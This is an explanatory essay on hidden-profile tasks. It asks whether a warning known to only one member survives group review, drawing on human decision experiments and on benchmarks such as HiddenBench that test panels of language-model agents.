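# Do Warnings Known to One Member Survive Group Review? Hidden Profiles in AI Panels and Human Safety Boards

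## What a hidden profile is and how a safety warning can become one

A hidden profile is a group decision task in which the facts that every member knows favour a wrong option, while the facts that only single members know would reveal the right one if pooled. Social psychologists began to study such tasks in the 1980s to find out whether discussion brings together what group members know. Boards that decide whether a rocket may fly or a drug trial may go on rely on discussion to do this. They bring in people from different specialities because each is likely to know something that the others do not. Engineers now set up groups of language models, the AI systems that read and write text, in the hope of pooling knowledge in the same way.

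Facts that every member holds before the discussion are shared information. Facts that only one member holds are unshared information, and a warning signal is an unshared fact that counts against going ahead. The psychologists Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, used a small example to show how a group can overlook such facts without anyone meaning to. Three people must choose between A and B. Seven equally convincing facts favour A and four favour B. All three people know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. The other six facts for A are split among them, two each. Each person therefore arrives with three reasons for A and four for B, and prefers B, even though the full set of facts favours A. Stasser and Titus called this distribution "severely biased", and later researchers called it a hidden profile.

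### The student election of 1985

Stasser and Titus tested how real groups handle such a distribution by asking students at Miami University to pick the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had sixteen attributes, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had eight good attributes, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. The participants read their descriptions, privately named a favourite, handed the descriptions back, and then met in groups of four to agree on a choice.

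In one condition, every member read all the material. In the other two, each member read only part of it, but each group of four had all of it between them. Each member saw two of A's eight good points and all four of his bad ones. In the "consensus" version, each member also saw all of B's good points and only one of his bad ones, so that the whole group would lean towards B. In the "conflict" version, two members leaned towards B and two towards C. The experimenters told everyone beforehand that other members might have information they lacked.

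| Condition | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A after discussion | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All information shared | 67% | 85% | 83% of 18 |
| Unshared, consensus for B | 25% | 20% | 24% of 21 |
| Unshared, split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% of 17 |

Across the two unshared conditions, 7 of 38 groups (18%) chose A, and each of the seven happened to contain at least two members who favoured A from the start. Discussion did not correct members' first impressions. In the consensus version, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Members then remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand, but showed no reliable gain in what they remembered of his faults. Stasser and Titus had expected the split groups to search harder and do better, but these groups did not.

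Candidate A was "best" only in the sense that the balance of the evidence favoured A, and Stasser and Titus avoided calling the choice correct. A third of the students who had read everything still preferred someone else before discussion. A safety review does have a correct answer, because the thing under review will either fail or not.

### A failed test before a launch

In an invented example, four people review a cargo capsule that is due to fly on Friday: a flight director, a software lead, a structures engineer and a parts inspector. All four know that the last five flights went well, that the software passed its checks, that the forecast is good and that postponing the launch would delay the customer by a month. Only the inspector knows that a release bolt failed to fire in a bench test on Tuesday, and that it came from the same batch as the bolts that release this capsule's parachute.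 The facts they share favor launching, but all four would wait if they all knew about the bolt test.

Now suppose nobody ran the test. The inspector knows that the capsule's bolts come from batch 12. The structures engineer knows that batch 12 spent the winter in an unheated store. The software lead used to work for the supplier and remembers that it changed its sealant shortly before that batch. The flight director once read that the new sealant lets in damp after some months in the cold. Each fact seems unimportant by itself, but together they give good reason to expect a misfire.

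In the first version, one person can already see the right answer but must get three others to act on it. In the second, nobody has a warning to raise until the members combine their clues, so if the chair asks whether anybody has concerns, they will truthfully say no. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, define a hidden profile as one where no member can detect the solution before the discussion. Strictly, only the scattered clues fit that definition. A looser definition requires only that the pooled facts reverse the conclusion drawn from the shared ones, so it also covers the lone failed test. The student election used scattered clues, with A's merits split among the members in twos, so its figures apply only indirectly to an inspector who holds one decisive fact.

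Scattered clues can also be lost when the people holding them share only their opinions. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) illustrates this with an order for a cable connector. One AI agent knows which of two equally likely types the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If they tell each other the types, they can settle whether the order is right. If they exchange only their estimates of whether it is right, each will say 50% whatever it has seen, and neither learns anything. Chu and Shen tested three language models on a fuller version of the task that added capacity and temperature limits. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing the underlying specifications to one reader gave it in all 60. A board that collects only opinions has the same problem as agents that exchange only estimates. It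 may still catch the inspector's failed test, because the inspector will vote no, but it has no way to catch the sealant.

### Boards, debates and panels

Human boards usually talk first and then either vote or let the chair declare a consensus. Groups of language models mostly follow one of two set-ups. In a debate, several models exchange messages over a number of rounds, and each revises its answer after reading the others. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) warns that the clash of views may expose an error or may pressure a correct minority into giving way. In the other set-up, the models judge without conferring. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, use "reviewer" for each model and "panel" for the group whose votes the system combines. A panel may also consist of people. The decision rule turns the separate verdicts into one outcome, and the most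 common rule is a majority vote.

Majority voting helps because reviewers seldom make the same mistake. If three reviewers each independently err 20% of the time, at least two err together only about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). Real reviewers are less independent. Hu and Qu had six models separately judge whether texts were harmful. The average model wrongly flagged 36.4% of the harmless items, and the majority wrongly flagged 21.6%. The majority's figure would have been 8.6% if the errors were independent, but the models tended to make mistakes on the same items.

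A hidden profile is about the worst case for this arithmetic, because the shared facts lead everyone to the same wrong conclusion. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a courtroom example with five pieces of evidence. Three jurors all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different exonerating one. Each juror therefore counts two facts against the accused and one in favor, so all three vote guilty. If they had shared their evidence, they would have found three facts in favor and two against.

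The effect of a lone objection depends on the decision rule. Under majority rule, the capsule flies on a vote of three to one. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines committees of models that accept code only when every judge agrees. Under that rule, the inspector's single vote would keep the capsule on the ground, whether or not the worry was sound. Requiring unanimity reduces misses, in which something dangerous is passed, but increases false alarms.

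### The path of a warning

The bolt test can stop the launch only if five things happen in turn. The inspector must notice that Tuesday's result bears on Friday's flight, then disclose it by stating it where the others can hear. The others must believe it enough to change their judgment. A stated fact's weight is how much it changes the judgment of those who hear it. The fact must also stay in the record, whether that is the minutes or the summary that a final decision-maker reads. Finally, it must count in the decision, which depends on the group's decision rule.

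Suppose, for illustration, that a warning's chances of getting through these steps are 0.9, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, each conditional on its having passed the step before. Its chance of surviving all five is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.108, or about 11%, even though it has at least a 50% chance at each step. If the chance were 0.9 at every step, the warning would still survive only about 59% of the time.

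The same calculation shows why finding the weak step matters. Making certain that the inspector speaks would double the warning's chance of survival from 11% to about 22%, while making certain that the inspector notices would raise it only to 12%. The scattered clues are much less likely to survive. If each of the four holders independently has the same 0.9 chance of noticing a clue and 0.5 chance of stating it, all four clues reach the board about 4% of the time, before anyone has had to believe or combine them.

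The chain is a simplification. An inspector with a veto doesn't need to persuade anyone. The steps can also interfere with each other, since a board that hears ten warnings at every meeting will probably believe each of them less.

Researchers on language models have begun to distinguish the ways evidence gets lost. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence that nobody states, evidence that disappears when a system compresses the discussion into a short memory, and evidence that reaches the final reader but gets the wrong weight. To illustrate the second case, the paper describes a supplier that has passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that keeps only the first fact contains nothing false, but it can still change the decision.

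Views differ on which step loses the most warnings. One view is that the warning never comes up, largely because discussion drifts to what everyone already knows. Another is that members do state their warnings but the others discount them. A third is that a member privately disagrees with the majority but withholds the fact or goes along in public. Some conclude that discussion itself causes the loss, and would have reviewers judge separately and then count their votes. Others doubt that the 11% is a serious problem, since many lone warnings are mistaken and a group that gave way to each of them would never approve anything.

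### Telling group failure from individual failure

If the capsule flies and is lost, the four may have judged poorly and would have launched even with the bolt test in every folder. Or they might have waited if they had all seen the test, in which case the fault lay in how the facts were spread and passed on. Experimenters separate these explanations by running the same task in a full-information condition, in which every member receives all the facts from the start. In the 1985 study, 83% of groups chose the best option with full information, compared with 18% with a hidden profile. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues pooled 65 such studies and found groups eight times less likely to reach the best option with a hidden profile than with full information. Researchers still use these tasks. *LLM Facilitation of Group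 Decision-Making* (2026) reports a hiring task of this kind with 138 three-person groups, and Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models, around the same comparison.

Much of what looks like a group's failure can occur in individual members, without any discussion. Faulmüller and colleagues had students choose among three applicants for a professorship. With full information, 87% of individuals and all of the groups picked the right one; with a hidden profile, only one group in fifteen (7%) did. The researchers then tested individuals without discussion. Some participants read one member's list of facts, named a favourite, and only afterwards received the other two members' lists in writing. Only 25% of them chose correctly, although no facts could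 have been lost in discussion. Of those who received all three lists at once, without naming a favourite first, 78% chose correctly. Three people with a 25% chance each, deciding by majority, would be right about 16% of the time. With only fifteen groups, that is statistically indistinguishable from the real groups' 7%.

Groups can also fail because their members forget what they read, even if they share everything they remember. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, repeated the 1985 design with fixed ratings for every attribute and cash for choosing the best candidate. When groups had to rely on memory, as in the original, 2 of 18 found that candidate. When members could bring their information sheets into the meeting, 12 of 12 did, although the facts were still divided among them. Participants working from memory had retained about a third of what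 they had read. The researchers calculated that they would have needed to retain 58% to have a better-than-even chance, even if they pooled everything they remembered. The memory rounds always came first, so practice may have helped the later groups, but the difference is very large. A safety board normally has its papers in front of it, so it is closer to the second condition, provided that the failed test is in somebody's papers.

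Chu and Shen apply the same check to language models. They compare the final reader of the agents' messages with the same model given all the evidence directly. In one test, the messages gave the reader an entire table of 1,024 entries, but it still looked up the wrong answer in 3 of 25 cases. It made no mistakes when given more room to reason over the same messages.

Researchers can repeatedly run a laboratory task both with the information divided among members and with all of it given to everyone. A real launch review cannot be rerun with the bolt test results in every member's folder, so accident investigators have to use minutes and testimony to infer what a fully informed board would have done, when they already know how the flight ended.

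## The view that warnings are lost because nobody states them

A fact is more likely to come up in a meeting if five people know it than if only one does, because any of the five could mention it. On the view that warnings are lost because nobody states them, this difference is enough to lose most warnings known to one member, even if nobody judges badly or keeps quiet on purpose. The parts inspector may never get to the bolt test if the group spends the hour on the forecast, the software checks and the last five flights.

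Stasser and Titus offered this explanation alongside their 1985 experiment and called it the biased sampling model. They assumed that members usually mention only a sample of what they know, and that this sample is biased towards facts many of them share.

### The chance that a fact comes up

Suppose that each person who knows a fact has the same chance p of mentioning it at some point in the meeting, whatever the others do. One such person stays silent about it with chance 1 − p, and all m of them stay silent with chance (1 − p)^m. The fact therefore comes up at least once with chance

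1 − (1 − p)^m

Cruz (1994), in *Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions*, sets out the model in this form. If each member of a group of five has a chance p = 0.3 of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all five comes up with probability 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83, and a fact known to only one comes up with probability 0.30.

If the inspector told one other member about the bolt test before the meeting, the chance of it coming up would rise from 30% to 51%, and telling two would raise it to 66%. Adding members who have never heard of the test would not change its chance. On a board of ten, shared facts come up 97% of the time, while the bolt test still comes up 30% of the time. The gap between shared and unshared facts also depends on p. For five people, it peaks at just over 53 percentage points when p is about a third. At p = 0.9 it is only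 ten points, because members mention nearly everything they know.

The student election shows how much damage this can do. In the version that led whole groups towards candidate B, all four members knew A's four bad points and B's four good ones, but only one member knew each of A's eight good points and B's four bad ones. With p = 0.3, a group of four would mention a shared fact 76% of the time and an unshared one 30% of the time. On average, discussion would bring out 2.4 of A's good points and 3.0 of his bad ones, against 3.0 of B's good points and 1.2 of his bad ones. A member who heard all of this and weighed every stated fact equally would still pick B.

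Stasser and Titus also expected a second bias, in which members more easily recall facts that support their current preference and feel that others expect them to argue for it. A warning counts against the option the group already likes, so its holder's p is probably lower than average. If it were half the average, the bolt test would come up 15% of the time.

People do not choose which facts to mention at random. A chair who asks the inspector for this week's test results raises p for that fact to nearly 1. Stasser and Titus also meant the model for questions of judgment, where no accepted line of reasoning proves one answer right. A failed test on the same batch of bolts is closer to proof than a candidate's views on dormitory visiting hours, so the member who knows about it may be more likely to mention it.

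### What human groups mention and remember

The 1985 results fit the model, but as Cruz points out, Stasser and Titus did not examine what the groups said. They could not show that nobody had mentioned the missing facts.

Cruz also describes a 1990 replication in which Boster, Hale and Mongeau had groups choose an assistant professor, and made the task more attractive to some groups than to others. Among groups that initially favoured the wrong applicant, 60% of those with the attractive task chose correctly, while the rest did about as badly as the students in 1985. Both sets were equally likely to mention the facts against their first choice, so something other than disclosure seems to explain the difference. Cruz replies that the researchers recorded whether groups mentioned these facts but not how much they discussed them, so the successful groups may have repeated them more.

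Cruz's own experiment gives the sampling model some support. Groups of four whose members had 38% of the facts in common chose more accurately than groups of eight, and more accurately than groups with 67% in common. Longer discussions did not lead to more accurate choices, though Cruz had expected them to. Cruz reasoned that members would start with facts that suit the favourite, then bring in the others once they noticed that the discussion was more one-sided than what they knew.

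Other researchers did measure what groups said. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, report two effect sizes from the meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), the same analysis of 65 studies that found the eightfold difference between hidden-profile and full-information groups. Information coverage, or how much of their unshared information members pooled, correlated with decision quality at 0.56. Discussion focus, or how much of the group's talk concerned that information, correlated at 0.25. Squaring these correlations shows that coverage is associated with about 31% of the variation in decision quality and focus with about 6%. Mentioning a fact seems to matter a good deal more than dwelling on it, which fits poorly with Cruz's suggestion about repetition.

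This is the best human evidence for the view, but it is correlational. Groups with careful members may share more and also reason better. Some of the correlation also comes from the design of the task, since a group that never mentions the unshared facts can hardly solve a hidden profile except by luck. Pooling could be necessary in all 65 studies without being sufficient in any of them. Nicholson and colleagues list some interventions that improved information exchange but not decisions, including a training course in "information-vigilance". Making it clearer which member knew what improved both.

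One reason pooling may not be enough is that members can state their facts wrongly. Lightle and colleagues had first shown each student ten of each candidate's sixteen attributes, and the students forgot most of them when they had to work from memory. In a second experiment, the researchers cut the total to seven attributes per candidate and showed each student four. Thirty-two students, in groups of four, made 40 group decisions. They recalled 84.9% of their facts correctly, got 12.7% wrong and left out 2.4%. If the groups had pooled everything their members remembered correctly and made no other mistakes, they would have found the best candidate 78% of the time. They actually found that candidate 35% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed among the three.

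Members' failure to mention facts explains little of this shortfall. The groups had checklists of every attribute to fill in as they talked. They completed 60% of the checklists in full, never left more than 29% of one blank, and in 93% of cases chose the candidate who scored highest, or tied for highest, on their own checklist. But the checklists contained errors. Groups recorded a shared fact correctly in 124 of the 141 cases where somebody misremembered it, but nobody else could notice when a member misremembered an unshared fact. Discussion therefore corrected errors in the facts that favoured the wrong candidate but not in those that favoured the right one. Of the 26 failures, 21 involved an error in an unshared fact that might have changed the result. The researchers estimate that the groups would have succeeded 67% of the time if they had corrected errors in unshared facts as often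 as errors in shared ones.

The students correctly recalled 75.7% of the warnings, meaning the bad points about the candidate they already preferred, which was the lowest rate for any kind of fact. This fits the second bias that Stasser and Titus proposed, though Lightle and colleagues calculate that it lowered the groups' success rate by at most five or six percentage points.

Lightle and colleagues conclude that these failures come mostly from the structure of the problem, and that hidden-profile experiments are a poor example of groups sharing information badly. Their argument applies only partly to a safety board. An inspector with the test report on the table will not misremember it, but if the report gives the wrong batch number, the inspector may be the only person who could find out. They recommend some duplication of effort, so that more than one person knows the important facts.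 The sampling formula gives a separate reason to do this, since a fact is more likely to come up when a second person knows it.

The checklist probably made disclosure easier than it is in most meetings. It listed every attribute, so the group could see from a blank box what to ask for. A launch form will have a box for recent bench tests only if somebody thought beforehand to include one.

### Language models and HiddenBench

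Forgetting affects the results less when the groups are made up of language models, because the experimenter can keep each agent's facts in its prompt throughout. Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, to test whether such groups would still fail.

In one of its tasks, four agents must choose whether to evacuate to North Hill, East Town or West City. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies ready, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has a driveway and some walking trails, that a mudslide blocks the trails, and that the school there is usable but lacks privacy. From these shared facts, North Hill looks like the worst of the three.

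Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. No single agent can see either danger, so the task is more like the scattered clues about the sealant than the lone failed bolt test.

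Li and colleagues wrote three tasks by hand and adapted five from published experiments with people. For the rest, they had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write 200 candidate tasks, each with a scenario, shared facts, unshared facts and a designated right answer. They ran each candidate ten times giving every agent all the facts and ten times with the facts divided among the agents, and recorded the agents' answers before any discussion. They kept a task only if at least 80% of answers were right with all the facts and at most 20% were right with the facts divided. Fifty-seven of the 200 passed, which brought the total to 65.

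The filter shows that a single agent can solve these tasks when it has all the facts and rarely can without them, so a group that fails after discussion has failed to bring the facts together. However, the same model wrote most of the benchmark and provided the answers that determined which tasks were kept. A different model might reach different conclusions from the same facts, and some models scored as low as 43.5% with full information.

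On the three handwritten tasks, the researchers compared GPT-4.1 agents with groups of people:

| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

When given all the facts, the people did worse than the GPT-4.1 agents, but discussion helped them more. It closed a little over half of the gap between their starting score and their full-information score, compared with less than a third for the agents.

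The main test covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions per task. After discussion, agents with divided information were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best. It gained 45 points from discussion and reached 67.1%, but this was 31 points below its full-information score. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion, and GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting finished 75 points below its full-information score. Models that did well when working alone did not reliably do well in a group.

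The models tested date from 2025. Their gains ranged from zero to 45 points even though they were about the same age, so the 30.1% average is a poor guide to how a newer model would do.

### Instructions, rounds and group size

The students in the 1985 study knew that other members might have information they lacked, but Li and colleagues did not tell the agents this. The agents therefore had less reason to speak up, because an agent that treats its briefing as shared by everyone has no reason to repeat it. Members of a real board come from different departments and would seldom assume that they had all read the same briefing.

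The researchers later varied the instructions, using GPT-4.1 on the three handwritten tasks. Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23.3% in the earlier comparison to 36.7%. Telling them to share everything they knew raised it to 46.7%, still well below the 73.3% the model achieved with all the facts. Asking the agents to be cooperative or constructive, or to reason step by step, left accuracy between 20% and 24%. When asked to be very conflictual, about a quarter of the individual agents ended with the right answer, but no group reached a majority for it.

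The 46.7% could mean that the agents left facts out despite the instruction, or that they stated them all and then failed to use them. Only the first explanation supports the view that disclosure is the weak step.

More time to talk made little difference. Accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds of messages, 20.0% after ten, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty, all far below 73.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions strengthen a wrong consensus, but these averages have error margins of three to ten points, so the drop at twenty rounds may be chance.

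Larger groups did worse. The researchers created new tasks for groups of five or more and again used GPT-4.1:

| Agents | Tasks | Right before discussion | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Sampling would produce such a decline if every extra member brought another clue the group needed. If each agent had a 0.8 chance of stating its clue, three agents would state all of theirs 51% of the time and seven would do so 21% of the time. The measured decline is steeper and less regular, since six agents did better than five. Each of the larger sizes had only five tasks, and the tasks differed between sizes, so we cannot separate the effect of group size from the difficulty of particular puzzles. Human groups show a similar pattern. According to *Interpersonal heart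 rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, larger groups tend to talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on shared facts, without necessarily making better decisions.

### What forced disclosure can show

Li and colleagues then tested whether agents failed to state their facts or failed to use them. They ran two altered versions of the discussion on 18 tasks, the three handwritten ones and 15 drawn at random. In one, called Reveal-All, they attached everything each agent knew to its first message, so the agent could not choose what to disclose. In the other, a separate agent acted as secretary and summarised in each round what the others had disclosed.

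| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to bring information out but can reason over it well enough once they have it. The transcripts also showed signs of this. Agents in the strongest groups remarked when a fact was new to them and asked what else was missing. Those in weaker groups agreed on East Town before the hidden facts had come out.

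The jump from 3.7% to 92.6% starts from an unusually low score. GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on all 65. Measured from those scores, forced disclosure would have added about 60 points for GPT-4.1 and 43 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Both gains are still much larger than any produced by changing the instructions.

The high final result is not very surprising. Once every agent's facts are attached to its first message, each agent has the same facts as in the full-information condition, and most of the tasks are in the benchmark because GPT-4.1 had answered them correctly at least 80% of the time in that condition. The result shows that the model can use facts it receives in other agents' messages, which was not certain beforehand, but it does not show that the model would use those facts regardless of how they arrived.

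Forced disclosure also makes it easier for agents to see which facts matter. In the evacuation task, four lists arrive together, each with the same seven facts and one unique fact. An agent can find the river, the dam, the truck and the fire just by comparing the lists. In an ordinary discussion, the news about the dam might be half a sentence in a message that recommends West City for its hotels, with nothing to mark it as important. A board that received four such lists would also find the warning much more easily.

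The timing also helps, because the lists arrive in the first round, before the agents have argued for anything. In the professorship experiment, students who named a favourite before they saw the rest of the evidence did far worse than those who saw everything first. People are not language models, but the comparison shows that a fact may have a very different effect at the start of a discussion than at the end, and Reveal-All tests only facts introduced at the start.

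The secretary's results are harder to explain if the only problem is that agents don't share their facts. A secretary can summarise only what somebody has already said, so the summaries should have helped very little if the decisive facts had never come up. With GPT-4.1, they closed less than a quarter of the gap between ordinary discussion and forced disclosure, so the case that its agents keep facts to themselves is fairly strong. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, they closed about two-thirds of the gap, probably because agents had already stated many of the facts but overlooked them until the secretary collected them in one place. The summaries may also have prompted agents to add missing facts, in which case the secretary was improving disclosure.

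Complete lists do not seem essential, since accuracy also rose sharply under a lighter protocol in which each agent shares one or two facts and gives a reason to doubt the leading option. But like the complete lists, this protocol directs the agents' attention as well as drawing out facts. A researcher could separate the two effects by leaving the discussion unchanged except for adding the missing facts after the agents have stated their preferences, each as an unremarkable sentence in the middle of an agent's message. If accuracy still rose above 90%, nearly all of the loss would be due to facts going unstated. If it stayed low, the agents would be failing to use warnings they had received.

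## The view that warnings are stated but given too little weight

The inspector may report the failed bolt test, and the board may still vote to launch. Some psychologists think many warnings fail this way. In their view, the other members hear the fact but give it little weight, because only one person knows it or because it contradicts what they already believe. If so, getting members to say more would change few decisions.

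### Influence before the meeting starts

In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) had groups of three read short descriptions of students and judge what grade each had received in a course. Members made their own estimates first and then agreed on one as a group. Some facts went to all three members and others to only one. The facts that all three had read influenced the group's estimates more than the facts only one had read, which is the common-knowledge effect.

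Once the researchers accounted for members' private estimates, the number of members who had read a fact had no further effect on the group's answer. Each fact had already shaped the estimates of the members who knew it, so a fact known to three people influenced the answer through three estimates instead of one. The groups were no more accurate than the average of their members, and members did not notice that shared facts were influencing them more.

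Simple averaging would produce this pattern. Suppose the inspector puts the chance of a parachute failure at 29% and the other three members put it at 1%. The average is 8%. If all four had known about the bolt test beforehand, each would have said 29%. The test therefore raises the board's estimate by 7 points instead of 28, whether or not the inspector mentions it.

This result would look the same if nobody had mentioned the unshared facts, so it does not by itself show that members heard them and discounted them. But according to Faulmüller and colleagues, Gigone and Hastie also found that groups failed to use unshared facts even when they had pooled enough of them to reach the right answer.

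Other experiments found that stating unshared facts does help. In *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three chose which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Groups chose better the more unshared information they discussed, while discussing shared information made no difference. Members' preferences before the discussion also affected the result.

The common-knowledge effect may also depend on everyone wanting the same thing. In *Political Deliberation, Interest Conflict, and the Common Knowledge Effect*, Myers (2018) paid 117 students in groups of three, partly for choosing the correct option and partly for getting the option they were assigned to favour. Neither this experiment nor a second one showed that a fact had less influence when only one member knew it. Myers suggests that people rely less on common knowledge when their interests conflict. In the first experiment,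 though, only two facts pointed to an answer, so an important fact was easy to spot. Members of a launch board also have partly conflicting interests, since some are responsible for the schedule and others for safety.

### Judging new facts by a first preference

A person working alone can also discount a warning. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave participants some of the facts about several job candidates. Participants then read a transcript of an invented discussion in which the speakers mentioned all the facts but reached no decision. They rated how important and accurate each fact was and made a final choice alone. Most of those whose first facts had been misleading still missed the best candidate. They rated facts that supported their first preference as better evidence than facts that contradicted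 it, and this difference helped explain, statistically, why they kept that preference.

Faulmüller and colleagues repeated the experiment with three applicants for a professorship. The students started with different selections of facts, but all eventually read the same 35 facts in the same order. Of those whose first facts favoured the best applicant, 76% chose that applicant at the end. Only 38% did so if their first facts favoured applicant B, and 23% if they favoured C. In both misled conditions, 58% kept their first choice.

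The same researchers' other experiment used plain lists instead of a transcript. Of the students who first named a favourite, 25% chose correctly, compared with 78% of those who did not. The lists show how a student can read all the information and still choose the wrong applicant. The best applicant was A, but the first list gave three good points and three bad ones for A, and six good and two bad for B. The other two lists added six good points for A and four bad ones for B. Subtracting bad points from good ones puts B ahead by 4 to 0 after the first list and A ahead by 6 to 0 after all three.

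Now suppose the student gives each later fact a fraction d of its full weight. A then scores 6d and B scores 4 − 4d, so A scores higher only if d is more than 0.4. A student who gives the later facts a third of their full weight will stay with B.

People may do this without any wish to protect their first choice. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that a fact that fits our beliefs seems safe to accept, while one that conflicts with them makes us check for a mistake. Because we check unwelcome facts more thoroughly, we find more weaknesses in them. A board that wants to launch might ask whether the inspector's test rig had a fault, or whether somebody had damaged that bolt. Those are sensible questions, but the board may never ask whether the last five flights used bolts from the same batch.

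The difference between 25% and 78% may be partly due to how the lists were labelled. The students who named a favourite first had a list headed "Your information", while the others' lists all carried the names of colleagues, and people tend to trust their own information more.

When individual members give information too little weight, this limits how well a group can do even if everyone shares everything they know. If each of three members has a 25% chance of seeing the right answer, at least one will see it 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³ = 0.58). The group would fail in 42% of cases even if a single correct member could always persuade the other two. The real groups chose correctly only 7% of the time.

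Majority members seem to discount warnings more. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that they were more biased than minority members in judging unshared facts, and less likely to find the right answer. The bias was smaller when the task had an answer that was easier to prove, but only if members did not know what the others preferred. A launch review may lose this advantage if the chair begins by asking who is in favour. Members may also do little to follow up a warning they have discounted. In Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003), *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, participants preferred to discuss and request information that supported their existing choice.

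### When nobody else can confirm a fact

When a member mentions a fact, the others can confirm it only if they know it too. Psychologists call this confirmation social validation. Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008) tested its effect in three experiments, reported in *Social validation in group decision making*.

In the first study, 231 students rated two applicants for a teaching job from 0 to 100 and then read the transcript of an invented discussion. The facts were the same in every version, but the other speakers sometimes confirmed them and sometimes said they hadn't known them. When the speakers confirmed new facts that contradicted a student's preference, the favourite's lead over the other applicant shrank by an average of 9.7 points. When nobody confirmed those facts, the lead grew by 2.1 points. Confirming facts that supported the student's preference had no reliable effect.

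In the second experiment, students read a transcript one page at a time. Every page contained more new facts against their favourite than for it. Students changed their minds after an average of 2.0 pages when the speakers confirmed the new unfavourable facts, and 2.7 pages when the speakers did not.

In the third experiment, 80 students each met two people who worked for the researchers but posed as fellow participants. The pair mentioned 16 facts that the student had not seen, 12 of which counted against the student's choice. When the pair confirmed the unwelcome facts, 79% of students changed their choice, compared with 50% when they did not. In the condition most like a hidden profile, where the pair confirmed only facts that supported the student's choice, 42% changed. By then, all the students had heard enough to see that the other candidate was better.

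It makes sense to trust a fact more when two people report it independently, but the students wanted confirmation only for unwelcome facts. They accepted an unconfirmed fact in favour of their candidate as readily as a confirmed one. A lack of confirmation should also matter less when nobody else could have known the fact. If the other three board members have never heard of Tuesday's test, that is no evidence that the bolt fired, because none of them was there. A colleague who has read the same test report can confirm only that the inspector is quoting it correctly.

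Students in the first experiment rated the quality of the new unwelcome facts, on a scale from 0 to 10, at 7.0 when the speakers confirmed them and 5.4 when they did not. These ratings can't be converted directly into weights, but the difference is far smaller than the 60% discount needed for a student to stay with applicant B. Lack of confirmation therefore probably explains only part of why people stay with a wrong first choice.

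Mojzisch and colleagues acknowledge that the discussions were artificial. Somebody commented on whether each fact was familiar, which seldom happens in a real meeting, and the facts were minor, such as whether an applicant was reliable or good with teenage customers. A failed parachute bolt is harder to dismiss, and an inspector can also bring evidence that doesn't depend on a colleague's word. Mojzisch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Parks and Cowlin in which unshared facts had more influence when groups could ask to see written records.

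### Majorities in language-model debates

Language models may give too little weight to a minority even when every agent has all the facts. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested this with logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from what the characters said. Most teams had three agents. Each agent first proposed a full solution alone. The team then discussed the characters one at a time, and every agent could revise its answer after each discussion. A majority vote on each character decided the team's solution.

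Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time, whichever model they used. Those that began in a wrong majority seldom recovered. Agents using Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 34.4% of cases and those using GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, but one team using the weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. Agents in a minority were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards first answers, although right answers may just hold up better when agents recheck them.

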